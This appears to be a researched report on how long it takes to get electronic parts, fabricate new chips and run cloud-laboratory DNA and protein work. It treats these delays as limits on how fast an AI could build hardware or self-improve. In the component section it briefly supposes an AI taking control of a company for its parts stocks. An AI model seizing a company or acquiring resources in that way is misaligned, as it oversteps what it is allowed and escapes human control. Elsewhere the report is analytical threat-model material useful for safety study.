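When distributors run out, buyers can turn to brokers, who resell surplus parts outside the manufacturers' authorized channels. A broker may deliver a part within days when the factory would take a year, but often charges many times the usual price.

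Counterfeits are the main danger. A counterfeiter may replace the markings on a cheap chip with those of an expensive one, or take used chips from scrapped boards and sell them as new. In a 2012 investigation, the US Government Accountability Office bought 16 parts from internet sellers and found that none were genuine. The investigators had asked for rare parts, parts with dates after production had ended, and part numbers that did not exist. The result shows that some sellers will supply fakes even for part numbers that do not exist, but it does not measure what share of brokers' parts are fake.

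Laboratories check parts by X-raying them, measuring how they behave and opening a few to inspect the silicon, which usually takes several days. *Quality Inspection Report for Electronic Components* (Read, 2026) reports that one company, White Horse Laboratories, completed more than 18,000 test operations in May 2026. ECIA wants companies to reject the grey market altogether (Read, *ECIA Calls on Industry to Uphold Authorized Channel Standards*). It represents authorized distributors, who lose sales to brokers, but its advice is reasonable for parts for brakes or medical devices. But an AI that needs ten prototypes could buy from three brokers at once and keep whichever parts pass the tests.

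### Substitutes, stocked parts and salvage

Paying more to avoid component delays is easier for small orders than for large ones. Małecki gave the example of a part that normally cost about 15 cents, for which one replacement had a 45-week lead time and another was available immediately for $2.80. Using the $2.80 part would add $26.50 to the cost of ten devices that need one each, a negligible amount, but about $265,000 to the cost of 100,000 devices.

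The replacement also needs testing, even if its datasheet looks equivalent. Engineers can often check a transistor in an afternoon. Switching microcontrollers takes longer, though AI should shorten the redesign. Regulated products are harder to speed up because a changed part can require new certification.

Designing around parts that are in stock works better than replacing unavailable parts later. The 37% in the earlier example applies when an engineer chooses parts without checking what is available. An AI could instead search distributors' stock before drawing the circuit, accept only parts with plenty on hand, and order them before starting the layout. All 100 parts would then almost certainly be available. The device might be somewhat larger, slower or more expensive than the best possible design, but saving months is usually worth that.

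The buyer can also order finished modules. A small computer module contains a processor and memory that its manufacturer bought earlier, so the buyer doesn't have to find either chip. The same applies to cameras, battery packs and motors with built-in gears.

Buyers can also salvage parts from finished products. During the previous chip shortage, Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the chip equipment maker ASML, said that a large industrial company was buying washing machines to remove their chips. A technician with a hot-air tool can take a chip off a board in minutes, but cleaning and testing it takes longer, and some chips don't survive. Removing a whole motor or camera is easier. Salvage can supply almost any part found in consumer products if the buyer needs only enough for one machine.

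Salvaging parts for 10,000 machines would require dedicated buyers, workers and test equipment. Used phones and computers contain a lot of memory, so salvage could supply some parts in volume, though other companies would probably compete for the same scrap. Salvage can't supply parts that have never been made or that are found in only a few machines.

### Air, sea and customs

The times below are rough door-to-door norms for goods leaving China in an ordinary month. Disruptions can add days or weeks.

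| Method | Time | Usual cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Express courier | 2–5 days | Parcels of boards, chips and small parts |
| Air freight | 5–10 days | Pallets, robots, urgent batches |
| Sea to the western United States | 4–6 weeks | Full containers, heavy machinery |
| Sea to northern Europe | 6–8 weeks | Full containers, heavy machinery |

A prototype can nearly always go by courier. Batteries are an exception, because international rules ban loose lithium-ion batteries from the holds of passenger aircraft and require special packing on cargo flights. A buyer can avoid some of the resulting delay by choosing a battery from a local supplier.

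Sea freight is slow, but in continuous production this mainly delays the first delivery. If a container leaves every week and takes six weeks to arrive, the factory waits six weeks for the first one and then receives one every week. Six weeks' worth of parts are then always at sea, which is a bigger problem when the design changes, because those parts may no longer fit.

Couriers usually send customs the shipment details before the plane lands, so most parcels clear within hours. An inspection or a missing document can add several days, sometimes a week or two. An AI could prepare the paperwork correctly but could not prevent a random inspection.

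Custer Consulting Group's *Electronics Manufacturing Daily* (2026) reported in July that the war with Iran had disrupted shipping lanes. The war may delay components more through shortages of materials than through slower transport. Chip factories use helium for cooling, and Małecki puts Qatar's share of the world's helium at 30%. Małecki expects a badly disrupted supply chain to take six months to a year to recover.

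### Tariffs and export controls

Tariffs mainly raise prices. A 25% tariff on $200 of prototype parts costs $50 and need not delay delivery. New rules can still cause delays while people work out how to follow them. In August 2025 the United States ended duty-free entry for parcels worth up to $800, and many foreign postal services temporarily stopped sending parcels there, though commercial couriers continued to deliver.

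Export controls are a greater obstacle because buyers can't get around them by paying more. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and magnets containing them. China makes about 90% of the world's strongest permanent magnets, and its officials have 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide on an application. Elon Musk said that month that the controls had affected Tesla's Optimus robot and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use.

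A robot designer can avoid the rarest ingredients by using a weaker magnet or a larger motor. Motors without permanent magnets also exist, but they are usually heavier for the same strength, which is a serious drawback in a robot's hand or arm. A buyer inside China doesn't need an export licence, so the location of the assembly plant can matter more than the design. Buyers in China are at a disadvantage for advanced AI chips, because American controls restrict sales to China.

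Simple parts can run short too. Nexperia makes cheap transistors, diodes and logic chips in enormous numbers. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company from its Chinese owner, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China. Some carmakers soon had to cut production. Eight months later, Sourceability still listed an "export issue" for Nexperia's logic chips and a 52-week lead time for its diodes.

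### Which delays are hard

The table sorts these delays over three months, for two sizes of order.

| Delay | Ten devices | Ten thousand devices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resistors, capacitors and connectors | Soft: buy from stock | Mostly soft with several approved makers |
| Scarce microcontroller or analog chip | Soft: redesign, or use a broker | Partly soft if another chip is available in volume |
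| Memory on allocation | Soft: buy modules or salvage | Mostly hard for a new customer |
| Motors, reducers and bearings | Soft if the design uses stocked sizes | Hard for custom parts |
| Parts with no substitute and no stock | Hard | Hard |
| Transport | Hard, but only days | Soft: use air freight, at a higher cost |
| Customs inspection | Hard, but usually short | Hard, but usually short |
| Export licence | Soft if another country or material will do | Mostly hard |

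Planning ahead can change many of these entries. A buyer who expects to need 10,000 machines in a year could order common memory, motors and microcontrollers now, before the design is finished, and accept that some will go to waste. An AI that takes control of a company that already stocks these parts could start much sooner than one that has only money.

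## Fabricating a new chip

A designer sometimes needs a new chip because no chip on the market will do the job. An advanced chip usually takes four to six months to go from tape-out, when the factory receives the finished design, to a tested device. It spends most of that time in the wafer factory, which builds it layer by layer and must finish each layer before starting the next. The designer can sometimes avoid this wait by loading the circuit into a programmable chip bought from stock.

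### From tape-out to a tested chip

At tape-out, the designer sends the pattern for each layer of the chip to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Software then adjusts the patterns, because features smaller than the wavelength of the printing light would otherwise come out distorted. A mask shop copies each adjusted pattern onto a photomask, a plate that works like a photographic negative.

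The shop draws the pattern with an electron beam. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, this takes 30 hours per mask on a conventional machine and 10 hours on one with 262,144 beams. Inspection and delivery take longer than the drawing. Mask makers in an industry survey needed about 7 days to draw, inspect and deliver a 28 nm mask, and expected to need 9.5 days at 10 and 7 nm. (The number of nanometres identifies a generation of chip technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) The foundry doesn't have to wait for an 80-layer chip's masks to be made one by one, because the shop works on many at once and the foundry can start with the first few.

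The foundry then repeats one basic cycle. A machine deposits a thin film of insulator, metal or silicon on the wafer. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto it, one small area at a time. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Cleaning then removes the remaining resist and any loose particles. In some cycles the foundry also fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, or polishes the surface flat. The early layers form the transistors and the later ones form the copper wiring. An advanced chip needs 600 to 1,000 steps or more.

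Unlike a circuit board factory, a chip factory can't make several layers at the same time. Adding machines lets it process more wafers but doesn't shorten the sequence of steps for any of them. Designers can split a large chip into smaller ones that foundries make at the same time, but joining them then requires advanced packaging.

After the last layer is finished, fine needles touch the contacts of every chip on the wafer to find the faulty ones. A saw cuts the chips apart, and a packaging company mounts the good ones on a base with external connections and seals them. A final test checks each packaged chip at its intended speed and temperature. ECIA allows four to eight weeks for assembly and test. A laboratory that needs only a few prototype samples can avoid most of that time by wiring bare chips into ready-made ceramic packages, which takes a day or two.

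### Days per mask layer

The industry usually measures speed in days per mask layer, where a layer includes every step from one lithography exposure to the next. Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that the best factories needed 0.8 days per layer. The average was 1 to 1.5 days. At the average rate, a chip with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days before packaging.

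| Product | Mask layers | At 0.8 days | At 1 day | At 1.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diode or single transistor | 6–10 | 5–8 days | 6–10 days | 9–15 days |
| 28 nm chip | 40–50 | 32–40 days | 40–50 days | 60–75 days |
| 14 or 10 nm chip | 60 | 48 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 7 nm chip | 80–85 | 64–68 days | 80–85 days | 120–128 days |
| 5 nm chip, older lithography | 100 | 80 days | 100 days | 150 days |

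These figures predate the first production of 7 nm chips, and foundries keep their actual cycle times secret. The best recent check comes from a talk on 2 nm manufacturing (Koike 2025, *Up and Running with Rapidus*), in which Atsuyoshi Koike, chief executive of the Japanese foundry Rapidus, gave 120 days as the standard time in a conventional factory. If a 2 nm chip has 80 to 100 layers, that is 1.2 to 1.5 days per layer, within the old range. The figure may be somewhat high, because Koike was describing competitors and cited only in-house research.

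The time per layer has probably changed little at mature nodes either. ECIA's guide, written after the pandemic, still gives 1 to 1.5 days per layer, though ECIA warns that this rises when factories run at capacity. Chips at 130 or 180 nm typically have 20 to 35 layers, so they spend roughly three to eight weeks in the factory.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has sped up fabrication of the most advanced chips by reducing the number of exposures. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength, so it can often print in one exposure a pattern that older machines had to split across two or three masks. A product director at ASML, which makes the EUV machines, expected them to save at least a month at 7 nm. But new processes start slowly and speed up as the foundry gains experience, so a customer of the newest node usually waits longer than one would expect from the number of layers alone.

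### How much of the time is waiting

In jms_embedded's forum thread *Durations of process steps?*, where people from the chip industry talked about production times, one participant put the average cycle time at 2.5 to 3.5 times what a wafer would need in an empty factory. By that ratio, the 80-layer chip would take about 23 to 48 days in an empty factory. This estimate is rough, but foundries don't publish their minimum times.

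Even the estimate for an empty factory includes some waiting, because wafers travel in lots of 25. Leachman explained that a wafer may spend only a minute under the scanner (the lithography machine), while 45 minutes can pass before the whole lot is ready to leave. A wafer travelling alone would avoid most of that wait. Other steps are slow even for a single wafer, such as etching the deep channels in some flash memory, which can take an hour.

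The queues are long because the machines are expensive and unreliable. Managers' top priority is to keep the lithography machines busy, so they keep wafers waiting at those machines. Other equipment doesn't break down, according to one participant in the thread, but it constantly needs small adjustments by an engineer. A customer rich enough to rent most of a factory and leave it idle could finish a chip in several weeks, because a nearly empty factory has almost no queues, but the factory would lose nearly all its other output.

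### Priority lots and the fastest runs

Foundries sell a cheaper version of this, called a priority lot or "hot lot", which goes to the front of every queue. For the most urgent lots, the factory clears the next machine before the lot arrives. Koike estimated that such a lot would take 50 days in a conventional factory, compared with the standard 120.

One user in jms_embedded's thread had recently paid an extra $2.5 million to get a 5 nm lot from TSMC, the largest foundry, ten days sooner, or $250,000 for each day saved. The user considered the price tolerable because it added less than 20% to the cost of the masks and less than 5% to the chip's total development cost. These percentages imply that the masks cost more than $12.5 million and development cost more than $50 million.

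Priority lots take up more factory time than they save. Suppose a scanner stands idle for half an hour before each of a priority lot's 80 exposures. The factory loses 40 scanner hours. At 250 wafers an hour, that is 10,000 exposures, enough for 125 ordinary wafers with 80 layers each. One priority lot of 25 wafers would therefore displace five ordinary lots. According to the user, each production line offers only a very small number of priority slots a month.

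The fastest well-documented production line is IBM's Project SWIFT, which in 1974 and 1975 turned bare wafers into working memory chips in about a day. Engineers cut the process time from almost 48 hours to under 15, partly by leaving out cleaning steps that were needed only because wafers had been sitting idle. An automated carrier moved single wafers between enclosed groups of machines. The line averaged five hours per layer, but the chip needed only four exposures. At the same pace, 80 layers would take about 17 days, though a modern layer involves many more steps.

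### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Jones argued in 1999 that drastically shortening the time wafers spend in production would require a new factory. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with government support, has built one in northern Japan with speed as its main selling point.

Conventional factories process wafers one at a time in some machines but load them in large batches into furnaces for steps such as growing oxide. Wafers may have to wait until the furnace is full, and the step then takes hours. Rapidus processes one wafer at a time at every step. According to a Rapidus (2025) press release, the company can also adjust the settings from one wafer to the next and learn from each. It replaces the overhead rails on which wafers normally queue with a grid like those in robotic warehouses.

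Koike claimed that this cuts the standard time from 120 days to 50, and the time for the most urgent lots from 50 days to 15. In *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, van Gerven (2025) called the 15 days unprecedented. The claim seems to come from a simulation that Koike published in 2000, which appears in slides by Rapidus's chief technology officer, Ishimaru. In the simulation, single-wafer processing cut cycle time by 40% with lots of 25 wafers and by 60% with lots of 13. Going from 120 days to 50 is a cut of 58%, close to the simulated result for lots of 13.

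The only measured result is from Rapidus, which started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and finished processing it in 12 days, 18 hours and 45 minutes. Testing took almost as long, and the company had measurements from working transistors on 10 July, 24 days after the start. But the lot did not contain finished products. DIGITIMES (2025) described the wafers as a "mid-stage integration" of core functions, and Koike did not tell reporters how many chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). The run is good evidence that wafers can move through the factory quickly, but much weaker evidence that a complete chip can be made in 15 days.

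Working products have taken much longer. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had working transistors but was having trouble combining them into SRAM memory cells, of which advanced processors contain hundreds of millions. Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) cited unnamed insiders who said Rapidus had needed stable SRAM production by the summer and was at least several months behind. At 24 days per round, Rapidus could have made and tested about 20 lots one after another between July 2025 and November 2026. If the insiders are right, fast rounds have not been enough to solve the problem on schedule.

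Rapidus has since postponed its most advanced AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. It still plans to start making standard 2 nm chips for cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028. A company executive blamed the delay on customers' rising demands, which forced changes to the high-performance designs, according to Design & Reuse's *Japan’s Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028*.

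Finishing each wafer sooner can also reduce a factory's total output. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that some single-wafer machines process fewer wafers than batch machines and are more complex and expensive. A factory full of orders could lose part of its speed advantage as wafers queue for the slower machines.

### Shared wafer runs

A small customer needs only a fraction of a foundry's normal order. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres, so a lot of 25 wafers holds about 16,000. A customer who wants ten can join a shared run, in which several customers put their designs on the same masks and split the cost.

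The idea goes back to a course Carver Mead taught at the California Institute of Technology. Each student had to design a real chip and passed only if it worked. *The Fab visualizations* recounts that Mead combined eight designs by hand on a single chip, which Intel made as a favour, and that all eight had come back working by January 1972.

Shared runs save money but add a wait, because each has a fixed deadline. Popular processes may have a run every month or two, and others only a few a year. With quarterly runs, a design finished at a random time waits six and a half weeks on average for the next deadline, and one that just misses a deadline waits three months. Chips on older processes usually come back three to six months after the deadline. These are rough norms, and foundries sometimes move the dates.

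Tiny Tapeout, which started in 2022, divides the space much further by putting many small circuits on one chip. A student or hobbyist can submit a circuit for a few hundred dollars. Every buyer receives the whole chip on a small board and selects the circuit to use. Delivery has typically taken six months to a year, but it can take longer if an intermediary fails, as when Efabless closed in early 2025 with Tiny Tapeout's chips still on order. Wafer.space, which launched that year, offers 1,000 copies of a larger design for about $7,000.

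Both services use older processes whose design rules anyone can download, which would suit an AI working remotely. Most foundries release their rules only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, which may take a new company weeks to arrange. Someone with an older design and enough money can also avoid waiting for a scheduled shared run by buying a full set of masks, which costs very roughly $100,000 at 180 nm. The foundry may require an order of several wafers or a full lot, but the customer can throw away any extra chips.

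A few chips with large features don't need masks. An electron beam can draw the pattern directly on the wafer, which saves the week or so a mask shop takes to make them. Drawing each wafer takes hours or longer, so the method suits prototypes and research chips but not production.

### Capacity at the leading edge

A large order for an advanced chip needs capacity at one of very few factories. TSMC was short of 2 nm capacity in December 2026, and its customers were considering Samsung as an alternative if Samsung could make enough working chips, according to an article listed by Design & Reuse. The shortage may last, since METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of Rapidus's business plan by Japan's industry ministry, forecasts that supply of 2 nm chips will be 10–30% below demand in fiscal 2030. The forecast supports Rapidus's case for public money, so it may overstate the shortage.

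Packaging can delay a chip even when the wafers are ready. An AI processor usually sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a layer of silicon or another finely wired base that carries thousands of connections between them. Few companies can make these packages in volume. Analysts estimated in late 2025 that Nvidia alone had reserved more than half of TSMC's 2026 capacity for its main type of advanced package. In late 2026, Intel began producing advanced packages with memory from three suppliers. This gives customers another option, but they would have to redesign the package to use it.

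Rapidus may eventually be easier for small customers to use. Heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* reported that the company wants to begin with customers who need small quantities of custom chips and could sell small batches before mass production. In April, TrendForce (2026) wrote that Rapidus planned to start making customers' 2 nm test chips by late 2026. The memory problem makes that timetable doubtful for any chip that needs SRAM, including nearly every processor.

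### Chips designed by AI

Designing a complex chip usually takes a team one to three years, so AI could save more time before tape-out than any foundry can save after it. Suppose design takes 18 months and fabrication takes 6. If AI cuts design to two weeks, the first chips arrive after six and a half months instead of two years. Fabrication then takes up more than 90% of the schedule, up from 25%, and doubling the AI's speed would save only one more week.

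Some early cases show the difference between design time and fabrication time. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2023 that a program had generated the circuit of a simple processor in under five hours. They had it made on a 65 nm process, and it ran Linux. A foundry takes over a month to make a chip of that generation, however quickly it was designed. In the more recent case of the AI-designed radio chips from Princeton, the AI also replaced human work on the layout but none of the foundry's steps.

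Much of the news in 2026 has been about design tools. *Rapidus taps Cadence AI agents to speed 2nm chip design* (Wang, 2026) reports that Rapidus was adding AI agents from Cadence, a design-software company, to its platform to shorten development and attract customers. Rapidus's own software is meant to turn a specification into a circuit and then a layout, using factory data to improve the design. TSMC previewed a design kit for AI agents in December. None of these announcements includes a finished chip and a dated schedule, so they are weak evidence of how much time the tools save.

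Better design can shorten fabrication a little. An AI could choose a process with fewer layers, or use an older node, where the chip would be larger and slower but come back in half the time. It could also ask the foundry to stop some wafers before the wiring layers, so that a respin affecting only the wiring could start from those wafers. Many new chips need a respin, so this precaution is worthwhile.

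### Programmable chips as a substitute

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a finished chip containing many small logic blocks, memories and switchable connections. Software works out how to set the switches so that the blocks form the desired circuit, which takes minutes for a small design and up to a day for a very large one. Loading the settings takes seconds, and the designer can change them as often as necessary. A designer who orders an in-stock chip on Monday could therefore have it running a new circuit by Thursday.

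Because of this flexibility, an FPGA typically runs the same circuit several times slower than a custom chip from the same generation and uses perhaps ten times as much power. It also costs more per unit, and it can't imitate unusual analog circuits, radio parts or sensors. These limits would matter little for a robot's motor controller, though an ordinary microcontroller might do that job even better. They would matter much more for hardware meant to run an AI faster, because FPGAs are usually slower than the AI processors already on sale.

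FPGAs are subject to shortages like other components, so a designer who needs 10,000 might get custom chips sooner. Companies often test a design on FPGAs while the foundry makes the custom version, so that the software is ready when the chips arrive.

### Delays that money can shorten

For a new 80-layer chip and a period of three months, the delays divide as follows.

| Delay | One lot | Large volume |
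|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a shared run | Soft: use another foundry or buy masks | Does not apply |
| Mask making, 1–2 weeks | Mostly hard, but short | Mostly hard, but short |
| Queues in the wafer factory | Soft with a priority slot | Hard |
| Process time, 3–7 weeks | Hard in existing factories | Hard |
| Ordinary packaging and test | Soft: package a few samples by hand | Partly soft |
| Advanced packaging | Uncertain for a new customer | Hard |
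| Need for a custom chip | Soft if an FPGA or processor will do | Soft if enough of them are available |

These times allow a rough test of Jones's guess that computing speed would double at most once a month. With standard production, an AI that designed each chip instantly could complete two or three generations a year. If masks and sample packaging took a week each, a 50-day priority lot would allow five or six. Only Rapidus's promised 15 days would shorten a generation to about a month. Even then, the AI would have just one lot of new chips, far too few to replace the processors in a large data centre.

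## Cloud laboratories and custom biological molecules

Custom DNA and proteins arrive much sooner than custom chips. A customer can upload the sequence of a small protein and learn within about ten days whether a laboratory could make it. Some laboratories are automated enough that an AI can design the experiments and interpret the results, though people still do much of the work in between.

### How a cloud laboratory works

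Customers of a cloud laboratory specify and follow their experiments over the internet, and machines carry out most of the steps. Robots dispense liquids into plastic plates with up to several hundred small wells, then move the plates to incubators and on to instruments that measure light, mass or some other property. *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS* (Smith and Hou) reports that Emerald, an early provider, has more than 200 different instruments.

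Customers of a cloud laboratory have to specify every step for the robots, including details a scientist at a bench could decide on the spot, such as how fast and for how many seconds to stir. Emerald Cloud Lab's customers define the whole experiment and view the results in one software application, according to the company's *No Shortcuts to the Lab of the Future*. The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* explains that an experiment can start within a few hours if the laboratory has all the materials in stock, but customers have to post any special samples. Emerald's chief executive, Brian Frezza, told the society that beginners need about ten experiments before using a cloud laboratory becomes easier than working by hand.

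People still carry things between the machines. When The Guardian visited Emerald, most of the staff doing this were former Amazon workers. Emerald had first hired scientists and technicians for the job, but they had too little to do. Staff at cloud laboratories also unpack deliveries, prepare solutions and deal with jams and spills.

### Providers in 2026

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, opened its Cloud Lab on 2 March 2026. Its announcement offered remote access to more than 70 instruments through a web browser (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). An AI agent checks whether the laboratory can run a protocol that a customer describes in plain language, and estimates the price. The lab launched with only three certified protocols, according to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*. Software can also place an order directly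 by submitting the sequences and an email address, and Ginkgo Bioworks returns a link to a payment page.

In Ginkgo's laboratory, each cart holds one instrument and a robot arm, and a track carries plates between the carts. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) said on an August earnings call that the laboratory had 105 carts and ran about 30 different protocols on an average day. Staff had recently added 50 of the carts and had them running experiments about three weeks later. They had built the carts in advance, so the three weeks cover only installation and debugging. A 97-robot laboratory that Ginkgo will build for the US Department of Energy should open by 2030, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

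Cloud laboratories, like factories, have queues. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates that should have spent 20 hours in an incubator stayed there for up to 30. Waiting for the next machine doesn't harm a circuit board, but a biological reaction may continue during the wait, so a queue can change the result as well as delay it.

The business has been unstable. Strateos, which ran two cloud laboratories near San Francisco, shifted its focus in April 2023 to automating laboratories on its customers' premises (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023)). Emerald still advertises remote experiments, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices* reports that it planned to cut 30 jobs and move some operations to Texas because it couldn't find suitable premises. Ginkgo's revenue in the second quarter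 of 2026 was $20 million, 48% less than a year earlier. It expected to use up $125–150 million of cash during the year and had $302 million left, enough for about two more years at that rate. An AI that relied on one of these companies could lose access for reasons unrelated to its experiments.

### Delivery times for DNA and proteins

DNA suppliers build short strands chemically, adding one letter of the genetic code at a time. Errors accumulate as a strand grows, so suppliers make longer DNA by joining short strands into fragments. For a finished gene, they usually insert the DNA into bacteria, let the bacteria copy it, and read the copies to find a correct one. These extra steps are why a finished gene takes longer to make than a fragment of the same length.

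| Order | Advertised time |
|---|---|
| Single short strand | 1–3 business days |
| Pool of many short strands | From 3 business days |
| Gene fragment | From 2 business days |
| Whole gene, small quantity | 10 business days, or 4–7 express |
| Whole gene, larger quantity | 13–20 business days, or 8–10 express |
| Test of whether a protein can be made | 5–10 days |
| Small binding protein, made, purified and measured | 7–11 days |

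The time for single strands is a rough industry norm. The other DNA times come from Twist Bioscience, a large American supplier, and generally count the time until an order ships. The company extended its two-day service to all gene fragments (Twist Bioscience, 2025). The times for small quantities of whole genes come from Twist Bioscience (2026), and those for larger quantities come from the company's page on express genes. The figure for pools comes from a company press release and is about three years old.

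Ginkgo sells both protein services. In the cheaper one, described in Ginkgo Bioworks' *Cell Free Protein Expression Validation*, the reaction takes 4 to 16 hours, so most of the five to ten days must go to other steps. The customer uploads a sequence instead of posting DNA, which suggests that the quoted time includes making the DNA. The default order costs $936 and tests eight proteins three times each. Genes can be up to 1,800 letters long, enough for a protein of 600 amino acids, the units that make up proteins. The customer receives a measurement but not the protein itself. The other service, listed in Ginkgo Bioworks' catalogue, also purifies the protein and costs $149 a sample.

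A laboratory with its own equipment can be faster. Harvard Medical School's *Cell-Free Protein Synthesis* describes a benchtop machine that tests 24 gene designs under eight conditions each and then makes more of the best ones, all within 48 hours. If a supplier shipped a gene fragment after two days and it arrived the next day, a laboratory with such a machine could have a small amount of protein within a week. Yudkowsky's 1999 guess of a week is therefore about right for a simple protein in 2026. Proteins that need mammalian cells, such as most antibodies, usually take several weeks.

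AI-designed proteins may take longer than this. According to R&D World, the DNA that encodes them more often contains long repeats and other features that are hard to synthesize, and Twist's express service excludes such complex orders. Many different DNA sequences encode the same protein, so a designer can often choose one that is easier to make. Suppliers also screen orders, which probably adds little time for an ordinary industrial gene but may add days if a specialist has to review the order.

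### GPT-5 and Ginkgo

The best-documented case of an AI using a cloud laboratory is a project that OpenAI and Ginkgo published in February 2026. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to Ginkgo's laboratory to find the cheapest way to make a green fluorescent protein that biologists often use for tests because its glow is easy to measure. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. Its many ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to guess.

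In each round, GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, with room for 78 recipes in four copies each, plus controls. A program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier results |
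| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, data tools, a rival's paper, better DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Designs scored against criteria written by experts |

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best published recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. The new recipe also produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. One exceeded the permitted volume, and the other had only two sugars in each well because of a unit-conversion error.

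It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The largest jump came in round 3, when GPT-5 was given internet access and the Stanford paper while Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to the Stanford one. But before GPT-5 saw the paper, it had already suggested the main saving in the Stanford recipe, which was to replace an expensive group of ingredients with cheaper, related ones.

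The $422 figure also depends on tests outside the automated loop. Staff tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the robots' plates. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the plates. When the team tried another of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, six reached a yield high enough to see in a standard laboratory test. The result is good evidence that an AI can run a long series of useful experiments, but weaker evidence that it found a generally better way to make proteins.

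### Why six rounds took six months

The six rounds took six months, or about 30 days each. The planned 20-hour incubation accounts for less than 3% of that time, and GPT-5 needed about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American. Smith and colleagues give no day-by-day schedule, but they describe a lot of other work.

The robots filled up to 146 plates in a round, using machines shared with other projects. Staff mixed the stock solutions, grew bacteria and turned them into extract, purified protein to calibrate the measurements, and loaded and unloaded the machines. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. In round 0, copies of the same recipe gave results that varied by more than 40% on some plates. Staff changed several solutions and tested the new ones by hand, which brought the typical variation down to 17%.

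GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 new ingredients, then ranked them at the team's request. Staff bought the ones that were for sale, but they couldn't buy most of the enzymes. Ginkgo could have tried to make a missing enzyme itself, starting by ordering its gene, but that would probably have added weeks.

This work sped up the later rounds. The first three took four months and the last three took two. With every ingredient ready and a small batch of plates, a round could take 31 hours: one for design, eight for filling the plates, 20 for incubation and two for measurement. Six such rounds would take about eight days, though each would test far fewer recipes. Most of the delay over the six months was therefore avoidable in principle, but better planning by GPT-5 alone would have removed only part of it, because much of the rest was manual work.

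### Two counts of the experiments

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in one part of the paper and 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates in another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger figures. The smaller count covers the plates that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds. The larger one probably covers everything the team ran, including repeats and follow-up tests, though neither account explains the difference. The two counts are at least compatible, because the additional 100 plates would have held about 65 recipes each, close to the average of 62 on the others.

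The recipes in the six rounds add up to 28,008, 1,519 fewer than the paper's total. OpenAI describes the 36,000 as "reactions" in one place and as unique recipes in another. The second description fits better because the team collected almost 150,000 measurements, about four for each recipe. Neither discrepancy changes the reported cost per gram.

### Newer autonomous laboratories

In October 2026 Google described AI agents that design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and revise their designs. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that the system keeps a digital model of the bench, which records the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. The system checks each plan against this model for collisions and empty wells before the robot moves.

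In one screening test, the agents identified a molecule that appeared to be better at recognizing myoglobin, a muscle protein. Control experiments showed that it did not recognize the protein. The agents then changed their design rules, and results improved in the next round. Without the controls, they could have spent several fast rounds improving the wrong molecule. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the sequences and supervise the robots.

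Other groups are shortening the time it takes to set up a new experiment. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) says that connecting a laboratory's instruments usually takes weeks or months, and that a shared standard for AI agents cuts this to hours or minutes. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a project led from the University of Toronto in which an AI developed the robot skills for an experiment on quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. The experiment had 19 robotic stages and 96 reaction wells, which spent eight hours at 60 °C. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

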